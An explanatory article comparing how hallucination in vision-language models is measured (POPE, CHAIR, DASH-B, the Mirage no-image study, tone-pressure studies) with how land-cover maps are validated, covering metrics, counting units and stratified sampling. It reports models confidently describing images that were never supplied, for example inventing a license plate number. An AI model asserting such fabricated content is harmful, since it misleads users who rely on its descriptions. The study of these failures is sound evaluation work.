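# Measuring hallucination rates in vision-language systems: what the validation of satellite maps teaches

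## How are hallucination benchmarks and satellite maps checked?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and responds in text, for example by captioning a photograph or answering questions about it. Its responses sometimes include content that the image contradicts or does not support, which researchers call hallucination. They measure how often this happens by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images and questions with known answers, and they report the result as a rate or a score.

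Remote sensing, the study of the Earth's surface from satellites and aircraft, has dealt with a similar problem for decades. A program makes a land-cover map by labeling each patch of ground in satellite images as forest, cropland, water or something else. Every such map contains errors, but nobody can visit every patch to count them. In both fields, people label a small share of the cases more accurately than the machine did, then compare the two sets of labels to estimate how often the machine is wrong on the rest.

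### Three ways to test for hallucination

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe a VLM as three connected parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numbers, an alignment network converts those numbers into a form the language model can use, and the language model produces the text. Developers train the encoder and the language model separately, align them on pairs of images and captions, then fine-tune the whole system on instructions about images. In one of the paper's examples of hallucination, a model's description includes a meat bowl, a bottle, a beverage and a condiment that are not in the picture. Li and colleagues counted only errors of this kind, in which a whole object is absent from the image. Wrong colours, numbers and positions are also hallucinations, and other tests cover them. The hallucination questions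 of the MME benchmark, which *RelCheck* (2026) uses, cover existence, count, position and colour separately.

The simplest test is a list of yes/no questions about the objects in an image. The tester already knows which objects the image contains, so scoring only requires reading each "yes" or "no".

One can also have the model describe the image and then check the description. The usual tool is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), a metric from 2018. A program picks the object names out of each caption and compares them with the list of objects that annotators found in the image. The result is either the share of mentioned objects that are absent or the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. Both depend a good deal on the wording of the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA, an open VLM, for a short caption, 32.7% of its captions mentioned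 an absent object, compared with 62.7% when they asked for a brief description. The brief descriptions were also about 40% longer, which leaves more room for error.

Free-form answers are the hardest to score. When a model is asked what a chart shows, for example, its answer can't be checked against a list of objects, so a person or a second model, called a judge model, has to read it and decide whether it is right. *ESC* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge for HallusionBench, a set of 1,129 samples that includes charts, maps and visual illusions. Another benchmark, THRONE, cited in *DO-Bench* (2026), checks free-form text for mentions of objects that aren't in the image.

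### The construction of POPE

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) is a standard yes/no test that Li and colleagues presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in December 2023. They used COCO, a large collection of photographs whose annotators had recorded which of 80 kinds of object each one contains. They drew 500 images at random from those in COCO's validation set with at least three annotated objects. (Their own text has "more than 3"; "at least 3" is from *RePOPE*, for which Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled all 500 images and found errors in the original labels.) For each image they wrote six questions of the form "Is there a … in the image?", which makes 3,000 in total. Three of the six name an object that the annotators had recorded, so the right answer is "yes", and the other three name an object that is missing.

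POPE comes in three versions, which share the images and the "yes" questions and differ in how the missing objects get chosen:

- In the random version, chance picks three objects from everything absent from the image.
- In the popular version, they are the three objects most frequent in the whole collection that this image happens to lack.
- In the adversarial version, they are absent objects that most often appear together with what the image does contain. A snowboarding scene gets a question about skis.

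The popular and adversarial versions are based on which objects models tend to hallucinate. Li and colleagues had counted the hallucinated objects in captions from four VLMs, and in an average image about half of them were among the ten most common objects in COCO. Models also frequently hallucinated objects that usually appear alongside something in the picture. The choice of absent object therefore greatly affects the result. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, ran a compressed copy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a later LLaVA model, on all three versions. Out of 1,500 questions about absent objects, it wrongly answered "yes" to 43 in the random version, 112 in the popular one and 182 in the adversarial one.

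A yes/no test is useful only if the answers are related to what a model writes when nobody asks it about a particular object. Li and colleagues checked this on two models. None of the 1,303 objects for which InstructBLIP answered "no" appeared in its captions, and for MiniGPT-4 only 5 of 1,445 did. When asked about objects that were in their captions, InstructBLIP answered "yes" for all 664 and MiniGPT-4 for 961 of 1,034. This is decent evidence that the two behaviours go together. However, a model may answer "yes" when asked about a refrigerator that is not in the image, yet never mention one in a caption. The check does not count such cases, so the share of wrong "yes" answers cannot be used to estimate how often captions are wrong.

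POPE dates from 2023, and papers from 2026 still report it, often for models about as old as the test. The set of questions varies between papers: *ESC* describes the full 9,000, *RelCheck* uses 500 per version, and *Beyond Logits* (2026) uses more than 20,000 drawn from COCO and two other image collections. Some papers report several kinds of test together. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing hallucination, gives LLaVA-1.5 an average POPE score of 87.7% (higher is better) and a CHAIR rate of 10.0% of mentioned objects (lower is better), but no formula converts one into the other.

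### The validation of a land-cover map

To validate a map, one selects a sample of places, obtains a better label for each, called the reference label, and compares it with the map's label. The sample can be tiny. In *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change*, Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2013) calculate that an invented map of forest loss and gain with 10 million pixels needs a sample of 641. The reference label may come from a visit on foot, but more often it comes from an interpreter who looks at sharper images of the place. When no sharper images exist, Olofsson and colleagues still accept the images used to make the map, provided the method of labelling them is more accurate than the one used to label the map.

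Specialists divide this work into three parts, a division that Olofsson and colleagues credit to a 1998 paper by Stehman and Czaplewski:

| Part | What it settles for a map | What corresponds to it in POPE |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling design | Which places to check | Which images and which objects to ask about |
| Response design | How each place gets its reference label, and what counts as agreement | COCO's annotations, and the rule for reading an answer as "yes" or "no" |
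| Analysis | Which measures to compute, with which formulas | Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score |

The division is useful because work on one part cannot repair a mistake in another. For example, a perfect formula cannot correct wrong labels, and if the places were badly chosen, even perfect labels describe only those places.

The written rules for validating global maps go back to two workshops, one in Ispra, Italy, in March 2003 and one at Boston University in February 2004. A working group of the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), through which space agencies coordinate their work, met there. Strahler, Boschetti and colleagues (2006) set out the result in *Global Land Cover Validation*. They asked for a probability sample, in which every place has a known and non-zero chance of selection. They also suggested that validation should take about a third of the effort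 of making a map, and called a map without it an "untested hypothesis". Their report was stronger on principles than on formulas. Olofsson and colleagues (2014), in *Remote Sensing of Environment*, supplied more of the formulas, extended the rules to maps of change, and showed how to estimate the area of a class from the same sample. Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025) updated the CEOS protocol in *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices*. Its editors released a draft for comment in August 2024, and CEOS endorsed version 1.1 on 17 November 2025.

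The three documents agree on nearly everything that matters here, and all three reject kappa, a once popular measure that rescales agreement for chance. Some of that agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the documents share four authors (Foody, Herold, Stehman and Woodcock). The field also doesn't always follow its own advice. Tyukavina and colleagues complain that many global maps are still published without rigorous, independent validation.

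### The confusion matrix

Both fields start their analysis from the same table. A confusion matrix cross-counts the labels a system gave and the reference labels. Jayakumar and Thilak published the counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial version of POPE:

| | Object present (reference) | Object absent (reference) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model answers "yes"** | 1,174 true positives | 182 false positives | 1,356 |
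| **Model answers "no"** | 326 false negatives | 1,318 true negatives | 1,644 |
| **Total** | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |

For a map, the rows of the matrix would be the map's labels, such as "forest" and "not forest". Olofsson and colleagues also recommend that each cell hold an estimated share of the total area, which corrects for sampling some classes more heavily than others. POPE's cells hold raw counts of questions.

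Most of the usual metrics divide one cell by a row total or a column total. Machine learning and remote sensing arrived at the same ratios under different names:

| Metric | Name in remote sensing | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Overall accuracy | (1,174 + 1,318) / 3,000 | 83.1% |
| Precision | User's accuracy of "present" | 1,174 / 1,356 | 86.6% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | Producer's accuracy of "present" | 1,174 / 1,500 | 78.3% |
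| Specificity | Producer's accuracy of "absent" | 1,318 / 1,500 | 87.9% |
| False-yes rate | Omission error of "absent" | 182 / 1,500 | 12.1% |

In remote sensing, precision is called user's accuracy, the chance that a user standing at a spot the map labels as forest will find trees there. Recall is called producer's accuracy, the share of the real forest that the map's producer labelled as forest. The false-yes rate is the share of questions about absent objects that the model answers with "yes". Of the figures in the table, it comes closest to what people mean by a hallucination rate in a yes/no test. Commission error, the remote-sensing term for one minus precision, is instead the share of the model's "yes" answers that are wrong. The same 182 wrong answers make up 12.1% of the questions about absent objects and 13.4% of the model's "yes" answers.

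The F1 score, POPE's main metric, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 here is 82.2%. The formula does not use the 1,318 correct "no" answers. Tyukavina and colleagues accept F1 for comparing maps but want user's and producer's accuracy reported beside it, because F1 weights the two kinds of error equally and map users may care more about one than the other.

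F1 also has a high floor on a test where half the correct answers are "yes". A model that answers "yes" to everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%. In 2023 MultiModal-GPT did this on the popular and adversarial questions. A model that says "yes" to nearly everything will also score about the same however the questions are worded, which weakens Li and colleagues' argument that POPE is stable. They put the questions to LLaVA in four wordings, and its F1 had a standard deviation of 0.78 points, against 3.22 for CHAIR across four caption prompts. But LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in the standard wording, and all four of its F1 scores lay between 66.67 and 68.65, at or just above the floor.

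Evaluators must convert the model's output into a "yes" or a "no" before they can fill in the matrix. Map validation has no close counterpart to this step, since a map already stores one label per pixel. With a VLM, evaluators can search the text for the word or compare the scores that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as possible next tokens (the units of text from which it composes an answer). Jayakumar and Thilak found evaluation code that compared the scores for "yes" and "no" in lower case without a leading space, two vocabulary entries that LLaVA-1.5-7B never produced in 9,000 questions. It always wrote the capitalised forms with a leading space. The faulty rule counted 660 correct "no" answers in the adversarial version as "yes". This raised the false-yes rate from 12% to 56% and lowered F1 from 82.2% to 76.1%, although the model's answers were the same. None of the six papers they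 surveyed for comparison states which rule it used, so readers can't tell whether the fault affected those results.

The meaning of "positive" depends on what is being tested. In a yes/no test, it means that the object is present, and a false positive is a hallucination. When researchers score a judge model, it usually means that the answer under review contains a hallucination, and a false positive is a clean answer that the judge wrongly flagged. High recall on POPE therefore means that a model recognises objects that are there, though it may still hallucinate constantly, as MultiModal-GPT did. High recall in a judge means that it misses few hallucinations. In remote sensing, Tyukavina and colleagues also use "precision" to mean how similar an estimate would be if the sample were drawn again.

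## What counts as one hallucination, and out of how many?

The 182 wrong answers that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave on POPE's adversarial questions came to 12.1% of one total and 13.4% of another. Free text leaves even more room, because evaluators have to choose what to count as well as what to divide by. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, the paper that introduced CHAIR, print a machine-written caption that reads "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The photograph has no bench. That is one error, and the rate could be almost anything:

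| Unit | Hallucinated, out of total | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Object mentioned | 1 of 3 (woman, cell phone, bench) | 33% |
| Claim | 1 of 4 (a woman is there, she is on the phone, she is sitting, the seat is a bench) | 25% |
| Character, if the annotator marks "bench" | 5 of 56 | 9% |
| Character, if the annotator marks "sitting on a bench" | 18 of 56 | 32% |
| Whole caption | 1 of 1 | 100% |

One can also count the images with at least one error. POPE includes three questions about absent objects for each image, so LLaVA's 182 errors occurred on 61 to 182 of the 500 images, or 12.2% to 36.4%. The published totals don't narrow this range.

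The organisers of SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 contest in detecting hallucinations, chose the character as their unit because it shows exactly where an error sits. They asked 27 teams to estimate, for every character of an answer, the probability that it belongs to a hallucination (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*). The drawback is that longer errors count for more. In one answer about a protest banner, all three annotators marked the word "smiley" (6 characters), and two of them marked a phrase about mathematical symbols (76 characters). Counted in characters, the phrase is almost thirteen times as large an error. The contest's overlap score divides the number of characters that both the detector and the annotators marked by the number that either marked. A detector that marks "bench" where the annotators marked "sitting on a bench" therefore scores 5/18, or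 28%, although it found the mistake.

The per-claim and per-answer rates can also drift far apart. Suppose a model writes 100 captions of ten claims each, and 50 of the 1,000 claims are false. The rate per claim is 5%, but the rate per caption depends on how the errors cluster:

| Where the 50 false claims fall | Captions with a false claim |
|---|---|
| Ten in each of 5 captions | 5% |
| Two in each of 25 captions | 25% |
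| Scattered at random | about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) |
| One in each of 50 captions | 50% |

Real errors probably cluster somewhat. Rohrbach and colleagues saw one hallucination lead to another, such as an invented cat followed by an invented chair. *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026) reports that 74.7% of answers in the contest's English training data contain at least one hallucination, with an average of 4.5 marked spans. A per-answer rate counts an answer with one error the same as an answer with many.

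### Pixels, blocks and claims

Map validators face the same choice and have a firm rule for it. The assessment unit is the point, pixel or polygon at which they compare the two labels. Tyukavina and colleagues want it to match the map unit, the smallest unit in which the map stores its data. Cost tempts validators to use larger units, since one sharp image may cover a whole block of pixels. They can sample by block, but giving each block a single label and comparing those labels is, according to the protocol, a common misapplication.

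For example, suppose a block of nine pixels contains five forest pixels, and a map also shows five but puts four of them in the wrong place. The map is wrong on eight of the nine pixels, but the block counts as correct because the majority label is still "forest". If the map instead misses just one of the five forest pixels, it is right on eight of the nine, but the majority label changes and the block counts as wrong. Users receive the pixels, so block accuracy describes a map they don't have. The protocol allows it to be reported only for a map that has actually been aggregated to blocks.

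Many maps have a minimum mapping unit, the smallest patch that can count as a class. If forest means at least half a hectare of trees, a 30-metre pixel (0.09 hectares) counts as forest only if it belongs to a patch of at least six such pixels, and whoever assigns the reference label has to apply the same minimum. The classes must also be mutually exclusive and cover everything, with an "other" class if needed, so that each pixel gets exactly one label and is counted once.

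The rule about matching units also applies to hallucination, but the right unit depends on how the captions are used. A website that publishes captions without checking them needs to know how many contain an error. Someone who takes single facts from long descriptions needs the error rate per claim. Grouping also works differently in the two fields. A block of map pixels takes the majority label, which can hide many wrong pixels, whereas a single false claim makes the whole caption count as wrong.

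The analogy is weaker when it comes to counting claims, because a free-form answer has no fixed list of them. For example, a model might describe a picture of a man with two goats as "A man in a red hat is walking two dogs". Counted by objects, one of three is wrong (33%). The sentence could also be split into seven claims: there is a man, there is a hat, the hat is red, he is wearing it, there are dogs, there are two of them, and he is walking them. The error rate is then 14% if only the dogs' existence counts as false, and 43% if the last two claims also count as false. Two evaluators who agree about the picture can therefore report rates that differ by a factor of three, so a per-claim rate means little without the rules for splitting and counting claims.

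The number of claims to check also depends on the model. A captioning model can raise its accuracy by leaving out the difficult parts of every image, whereas users would notice if a mapmaker left out the difficult half of a country.

### CHAIR and the length of a caption

CHAIR avoids the splitting problem with a closed list. Rohrbach and colleagues restricted it to COCO's 80 kinds of object and wrote a program that maps synonyms onto them ("player" becomes "person"). An object counts as present if COCO's annotators outlined it or if one of the human-written captions mentions it. With either source alone, the program flagged objects that were really there. The two formulas are:

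CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

CHAIRi is a commission error. The "s" stands for "sentence", since captions in 2018 were one sentence long.

A closed list has its own problems. A hallucinated lamp, for example, is not on the list, so it counts as neither an error nor a mention. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen3VL-8B-Instruct often mentioned colours. CHAIR mistook the colour "orange" for the fruit and flagged it, so the researchers dropped the word from their main results. A judge model can handle more than 80 objects, but it also has to assess remarks about mood or style, which no list of objects can confirm. The judge prompt in *Watch Closely* (2025) allows a third verdict, "cannot judge", for these. Evaluators then have to decide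 whether to keep such remarks in the denominator, which would let a model lower its hallucination rate by making more of them.

The bigger weakness of CHAIR is caption length. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe the same 400 images under three length limits:

| Limit | Average length | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
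|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 49.5 words | 28.0% | 10.7% |
| 80 tokens | 60.8 words | 36.5% | 13.8% |
| 128 tokens | 84.2 words | 51.3% | 17.9% |

The model's visual ability is the same in all three rows. Part of the rise in CHAIRs comes from captions mentioning more objects. If each mentioned object has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a caption with three objects contains an error 27% of the time and one with six objects 47% of the time. CHAIRi would be 10% in both cases. But here CHAIRi rose too, so later mentions must be more likely to be wrong than early ones.

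Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, argue that length itself does not cause the extra hallucinations. Hallucinated objects appeared earlier in the answer when they cropped the images to about a third of their area, and when they put two descriptive sentences in the prompt and asked for other details. In their view, a model starts to guess when it runs out of objects it recognises. The prompt experiment is weak evidence for this, because a model that continues someone else's description is in effect partway through a long caption. The cropping result is harder to explain by length. The cause hardly matters for scoring, because either way a model that stops early leaves out the mentions most likely to be hallucinated.

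Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious link between length and hallucination, but their captions averaged about nine words. Modern descriptions run to 50 or 100 words. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) reports that InstructBLIP hallucinated around ten times as much in long captions as in short ones.

This makes it hard to judge methods that claim to reduce hallucination. In the comparisons in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a rival method, VTI, lowered CHAIRs from 53% to 36%, but it also shortened the captions from 96 words to 78 and did not improve CHAIRi. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) partly corrects for length by cutting all captions to their first 64 tokens before scoring, but captions already under that limit can still differ in length.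 Sandhu and colleagues applied the same limit to LLaVA with and without their own fix, and the model still wrote 28 words with the fix and 50 without it.

### Omissions

Neither CHAIR formula measures what a caption leaves out, so researchers add recall, which some benchmarks call coverage. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) defines recall as the share of the reference objects that the captions mention.

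Without a length limit of this kind, the fix of Sandhu and colleagues lowered CHAIRi from 15.6% to 9.6% and recall from 78% to 70%. Whether that is progress depends on how one averages the two. If one minus CHAIRi serves as precision, F1 falls from 81% to 79%, so the original model wins. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) uses a weighted version instead, because a faithful caption need not mention every object:

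F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), with β = 0.2

By this measure the fixed model scores higher, 89% to 84%. Because β is small, omissions have very little effect on the score. At a precision of 90%, doubling recall from 40% to 80% raises the score only from 86% to 90%. The right weight depends on how much omissions matter to the user, which varies. Rohrbach and colleagues cite interviews with visually impaired people, some of whom preferred fuller captions and some more correct ones.

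### Refusals and hedged answers

A refusal that names no objects omits everything in the image, but it counts as a clean caption in CHAIRs and adds nothing to the numerator or denominator of CHAIRi. Suppose a model hallucinates on 40 images out of 100 and then learns to refuse on 20 of those 40. Its hallucination rate falls to 20% of all images, but it is 25% of the 80 images the model still describes. Both rates are correct, and a reader needs the number of refusals to tell which is which.

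Two studies from 2026 look at the reverse situation, in which refusing is the right thing to do. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, generated 600 images that lack the detail in question, such as a badge with a blurred name or a clock without hands. They put five increasingly forceful prompts to three VLMs. In the follow-up, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, extended this to 800 images and nine models, with 4,000 answers from each. Both studies report a rate and a severity score from 1 to 5. GPT-4o-mini assigns the severity from the text alone, without seeing the image, and the follow-up treats level 3 and above as hallucination. The rate comes from human annotators in the first study and from fixed rules in the second, and hedged answers fare differently:

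| Answer about an unreadable clock | Annotators (Hong and colleagues) | Rules (Jiang and colleagues) | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The time can't be determined | Clean | Clean | 1 |
| It might be around 10:10 | Clean, if they find the uncertainty appropriate | Hallucination | 3 |
| The time is 3:42 | Hallucination | Hallucination | 4 |

A clean label doesn't always mean that the model noticed the problem. One model, told to name the badge's owner "without refusal, explanation, or deviation", declined on privacy grounds, as if the name were legible. The prompts also differ in task as well as tone. In the examples from both studies, the mildest prompt asks whether the name is clearly visible, yes or no, and the other four ask for a transcription, so some of the sharp rise that Hong and colleagues found between the first and second levels may come from the change of task. In the follow-up's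 questions about absent objects, some of the stronger prompts tell the model to answer "PRESENT" when in doubt, and a model that does so is counted as hallucinating.

In the follow-up, stronger prompts generally raised the rate. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 23% at the mildest level to 42% at the harshest. But Gemma-4-E4B-IT rose from 1.5% to 13.5% at the middle level, then fell to 0.1% at the harshest.

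Mean severity doesn't determine the hallucination rate. A mean of 2 could come from a model whose answers are all at level 2, with no hallucinations, or from one with a quarter of its answers at level 5 and the rest at level 1. But the mean does limit how high the rate can be. InternVL2.5-8B had a mean severity of 1.13. Since every answer scores at least 1 and every hallucination at least 3, at most about 6.5% of its answers can have been hallucinations according to the judge. The rule-based rate was 14.4%. (The paper's text gives 3.42%, but its rates for the five tones are all between 14.1% and 14.6%.) So at least about 300 of the 4,000 answers must have been hallucinations under the rules but not according to the judge.

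The two methods disagree about which answers are hallucinations. Jiang and colleagues explain such gaps as the difference between how often a model fabricates and how boldly, but that can't be the whole explanation here, since even a timid fabrication belongs at level 3. The disagreement changes which model ranks best. InternVL2.5-8B is the safest of the nine models by severity, ahead of Gemma-4-E4B-IT at 1.23, but Gemma is well ahead by rate. Gemma's published average of 2.05% is too low to fit its tone-level figures, which put the true average between 3.0% and 8.4%, still far below 14.4%.

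## Which images and questions does a benchmark score speak for?

Gemma's low hallucination rate comes from 800 generated images that Jiang and colleagues designed to leave out what the prompts ask about. Most pictures on people's phones are not like these. Applying the rate to the images people actually send to Gemma therefore requires a further inference. Survey statisticians have rules for when such an inference is justified, and map validators adopted them almost unchanged.

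### Random and convenient samples

The target population is every case a rate is supposed to describe. For a land-cover map, it is every pixel. For an app that describes photographs, it might be every question users ask in a year. The sampling frame is what the sample actually comes from. Tyukavina and colleagues distinguish list frames, such as a list of all pixels, from area frames, which are boundaries within which a validator can place points anywhere. Each unit in the frame has an inclusion probability, the chance that the sample will contain it.

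In a probability sample, the validator knows every unit's chance of selection, and none is zero. These chances determine how many units each sampled one represents. For example, a pixel with a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection represents 10,000 pixels. Because the random draw does not depend on whether the map is right at a given place, estimates weighted this way are correct on average over repeated draws, wherever the errors are.

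Convenience samples have no such guarantee. Suppose validators only visit places near roads, which make up a fifth of the country, and the map is right on 95% of the land there but on 75% elsewhere. They will report an accuracy of about 95%, but the accuracy for the whole country is 79%, and visiting more places near roads won't bring their estimate closer to that figure. Tyukavina and colleagues would accept the validators' data if the claim were limited to land near roads, though they consider this less satisfactory.

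In practice some units always drop out, for example because clouds hide them or they are too dangerous to visit. Olofsson and colleagues ask validators to report how much of the area they lost. But they can hardly imagine unknown inclusion probabilities being acceptable in rigorous research, because the estimates are calculated from those probabilities.

### A stratified estimate

Simple random sampling wastes effort when the interesting cases are rare. Validators therefore often divide the population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. Here is how that might work for a log of 100,000 questions that users asked a VLM:

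| Stratum | Questions in the log | Weight | Sampled | Hallucinations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos | 90,000 | 0.9 | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Hard images | 10,000 | 0.1 | 300 | 60 | 20% |

Pooling the two samples gives 66 hallucinations in 600 answers, or 11%. That is a poor estimate for the log, because hard images make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the log. The stratified estimator corrects for this by multiplying each stratum's rate by the stratum's weight, its share of the population:

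estimated rate = Σ W_h × p_h = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

The margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points either way (at 95% confidence). Counting gives the same estimate. Each sampled question about an ordinary photo represents 300 in the log, so the 6 errors represent 1,800. Each sampled question about a hard image represents 33.3, so the 60 errors represent 2,000. The total is 3,800 hallucinations in 100,000 answers, more than half of them on hard images.

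A simple random sample of 600 would have estimated the overall rate about as well. But it would have contained only about 60 hard images, and the margin on their rate would have been 10 points instead of 4.5. As a rule of thumb, Tyukavina and colleagues want at least 50 units in each stratum. They also give a formula for the split that makes the overall estimate most precise, in which each stratum's sample is proportional to

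N_h × √(p_h × (1 − p_h))

where N_h is the number of units in the stratum. Here it would assign about 455 questions to ordinary photos and 145 to hard images, and narrow the margin from 1.5 points to 1.3. The formula needs a guess at the rates in advance, which can come from a small pilot sample.

Readers can't calculate the 3.8% from the pooled 11% alone, but with a published rate for each stratum they can apply their own weights. An app where 30% of the questions concern hard images would have a rate of 7.4%, provided that its hard images are about as hard as those in the sample.

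### The populations behind POPE

POPE's 500 images are a probability sample, since Li and colleagues drew them at random from part of COCO. Its questions about absent objects are a probability sample only in the random version. If the annotators recorded 5 of the 80 kinds of object in an image, each of the 75 absent kinds has a 4% chance of appearing in a question in that version. The popular version always includes the three most common absent kinds and never includes the other 72. The adversarial version is equally selective.

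The false-yes rates of 2.9%, 7.5% and 12.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, calculated from Jayakumar and Thilak's counts, are therefore estimates for three different populations of questions. The first is for questions about any absent COCO object, the second for questions about common absent objects, and the third for questions about absent objects that would fit the scene. All three are legitimate, but turning them into a rate for users would require weights, such as how often people ask about skis that aren't in the image, and POPE doesn't provide them.

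COCO's images are also not a random sample of the pictures people ask about, and its 80 kinds of object leave out nearly everything a picture could contain. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) argue in *DASH* that tests built on such small collections underestimate hallucination. Their own search provides some evidence for this, since it found many more errors for rare objects than for common ones.

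### Images selected for fooling models

DASH is a program that searches ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for pictures that make a VLM answer "yes" about an absent object. Augustin and colleagues ran it for 380 kinds of object and three VLMs. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead a VLM about the object. In a second variant, an image generator turns each description into a picture, and the program adjusts the generator's input until the VLM answers "yes" while a separate object detector finds nothing.
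2. For each description or generated picture, the program retrieves 20 similar images from ReLAION-5B. It keeps those on which the VLM answers "yes" and the detector finds nothing.
3. For each image it keeps, it retrieves 50 lookalikes, repeats the test, and groups the images that pass into clusters.

The search produced about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters. PaliGemma, one of the three VLMs, answered "yes" when asked whether it could see a sausage in pictures of baobab trees, or an apple in pictures of colourful rubber boots. A person writing test questions by hand would probably not have thought of these pairings.

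Augustin and colleagues then built a benchmark, DASH-B, from the images that also fooled two further models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B. Two people confirmed that the object was absent, for a selection of 70 objects, which left 1,341 images. The researchers added about as many images that do contain the object. The false-yes rates of four models that played no part in the selection are far higher than on POPE:

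| Model | False-yes rate on POPE | False-yes rate on DASH-B |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 (3B) | 2.7% | 59.1% |
| Ovis2-8B | 5.1% | 55.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 4.2% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.3% (valid replies only) | 23.3% |

The population behind the right-hand column is hard to describe except by how its images were selected. They are web images that resemble a scene a language model or an image generator proposed as a trap, and at least one of three older VLMs failed on each of them, as did both Qwen and Llama. Qwen and Llama have a false-yes rate of 100% on these images by construction, yet they were the least susceptible to such traps of all the models tested. On images that DASH had found for other models, Llama's false-yes rate averaged 11% and Qwen's 18%, compared with 56% for the Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT. That LLaVA-NeXT model has a false-yes rate of 89.6% on DASH-B, so it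 would rank above both. Augustin and colleagues sensibly leave Qwen and Llama out of their results and warn that the scores of the three source models are biased.

The stratified estimator shows what is missing. Call the images that would pass DASH-B's filters the hard stratum, and let w be its share of the images in use:

overall rate = w × rate on the hard stratum + (1 − w) × rate on everything else

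DASH-B at best gives the first of these rates. PaliGemma 2's 59% adds 6 points to its overall rate if w is one in ten, and 0.06 points if w is one in a thousand. One could estimate w for web images by applying the filters to a random sample of ReLAION-5B, though the sample would have to be enormous if the stratum is very rare.

Map validators also seek out errors. To catch forest loss that a map missed, Tyukavina and colleagues suggest a buffer stratum, such as a one-pixel-wide strip around the mapped loss, because missed pixels tend to lie there. Validators sample this strip heavily, but they know its area and also sample the land outside it.

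The population a benchmark score describes also includes the wording of the question. DASH found its images by asking "Can you see a … in this image?" When Augustin and colleagues asked PaliGemma about the same images using "Is … in the image?", which is close to a wording from its training, only 31% of the answers were "yes". The two LLaVA-NeXT models' answers changed much less across the eleven wordings tested.

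### Questions that need no image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images for *Mirage* (March 2026) and sent them to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models with no image attached. According to a judge model, every model described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Asked for the number on a license plate, Gemini 3 Pro answered BYR 3342, from Texas. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described the missing image without any sign of doubt in 90% to 100% of cases.

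Those rates are for questions sent to the models through a programming interface. Asadi and colleagues noticed that models pointed out the missing image more often in the companies' own chat apps. The rate in actual use also depends on how often an upload fails without the user noticing, which the 200 questions can't measure.

The same habit affects ordinary benchmarks. On six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when they answered without the images. This overstates the problem somewhat, because some of those answers were lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 80% with the images would keep 62.5% of its accuracy by tossing a coin. But luck can't explain another result from the same study. A small text-only model, trained on 100,000 questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA without the X-rays, beat all the large multimodal models on a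 held-out test set and outscored radiologists by more than 10%. The questions must contain patterns that give away the answers, and a doctor's question about a new patient would presumably not contain them.

As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. Each model first takes the benchmark without images, and the filter deletes every question that at least one of them gets right. The models then take what is left, this time with the images. The paper puts the share of deleted questions at "one half to three fourth" in one place, but its counts for three benchmarks give 74% to 77%:

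| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro trade second and third place on the first two benchmarks. The new gaps between them are about 5 questions on MMMU-Pro and 10 on MedXpertQA-MM, so the swaps are weak evidence that the original order was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro stays first throughout.

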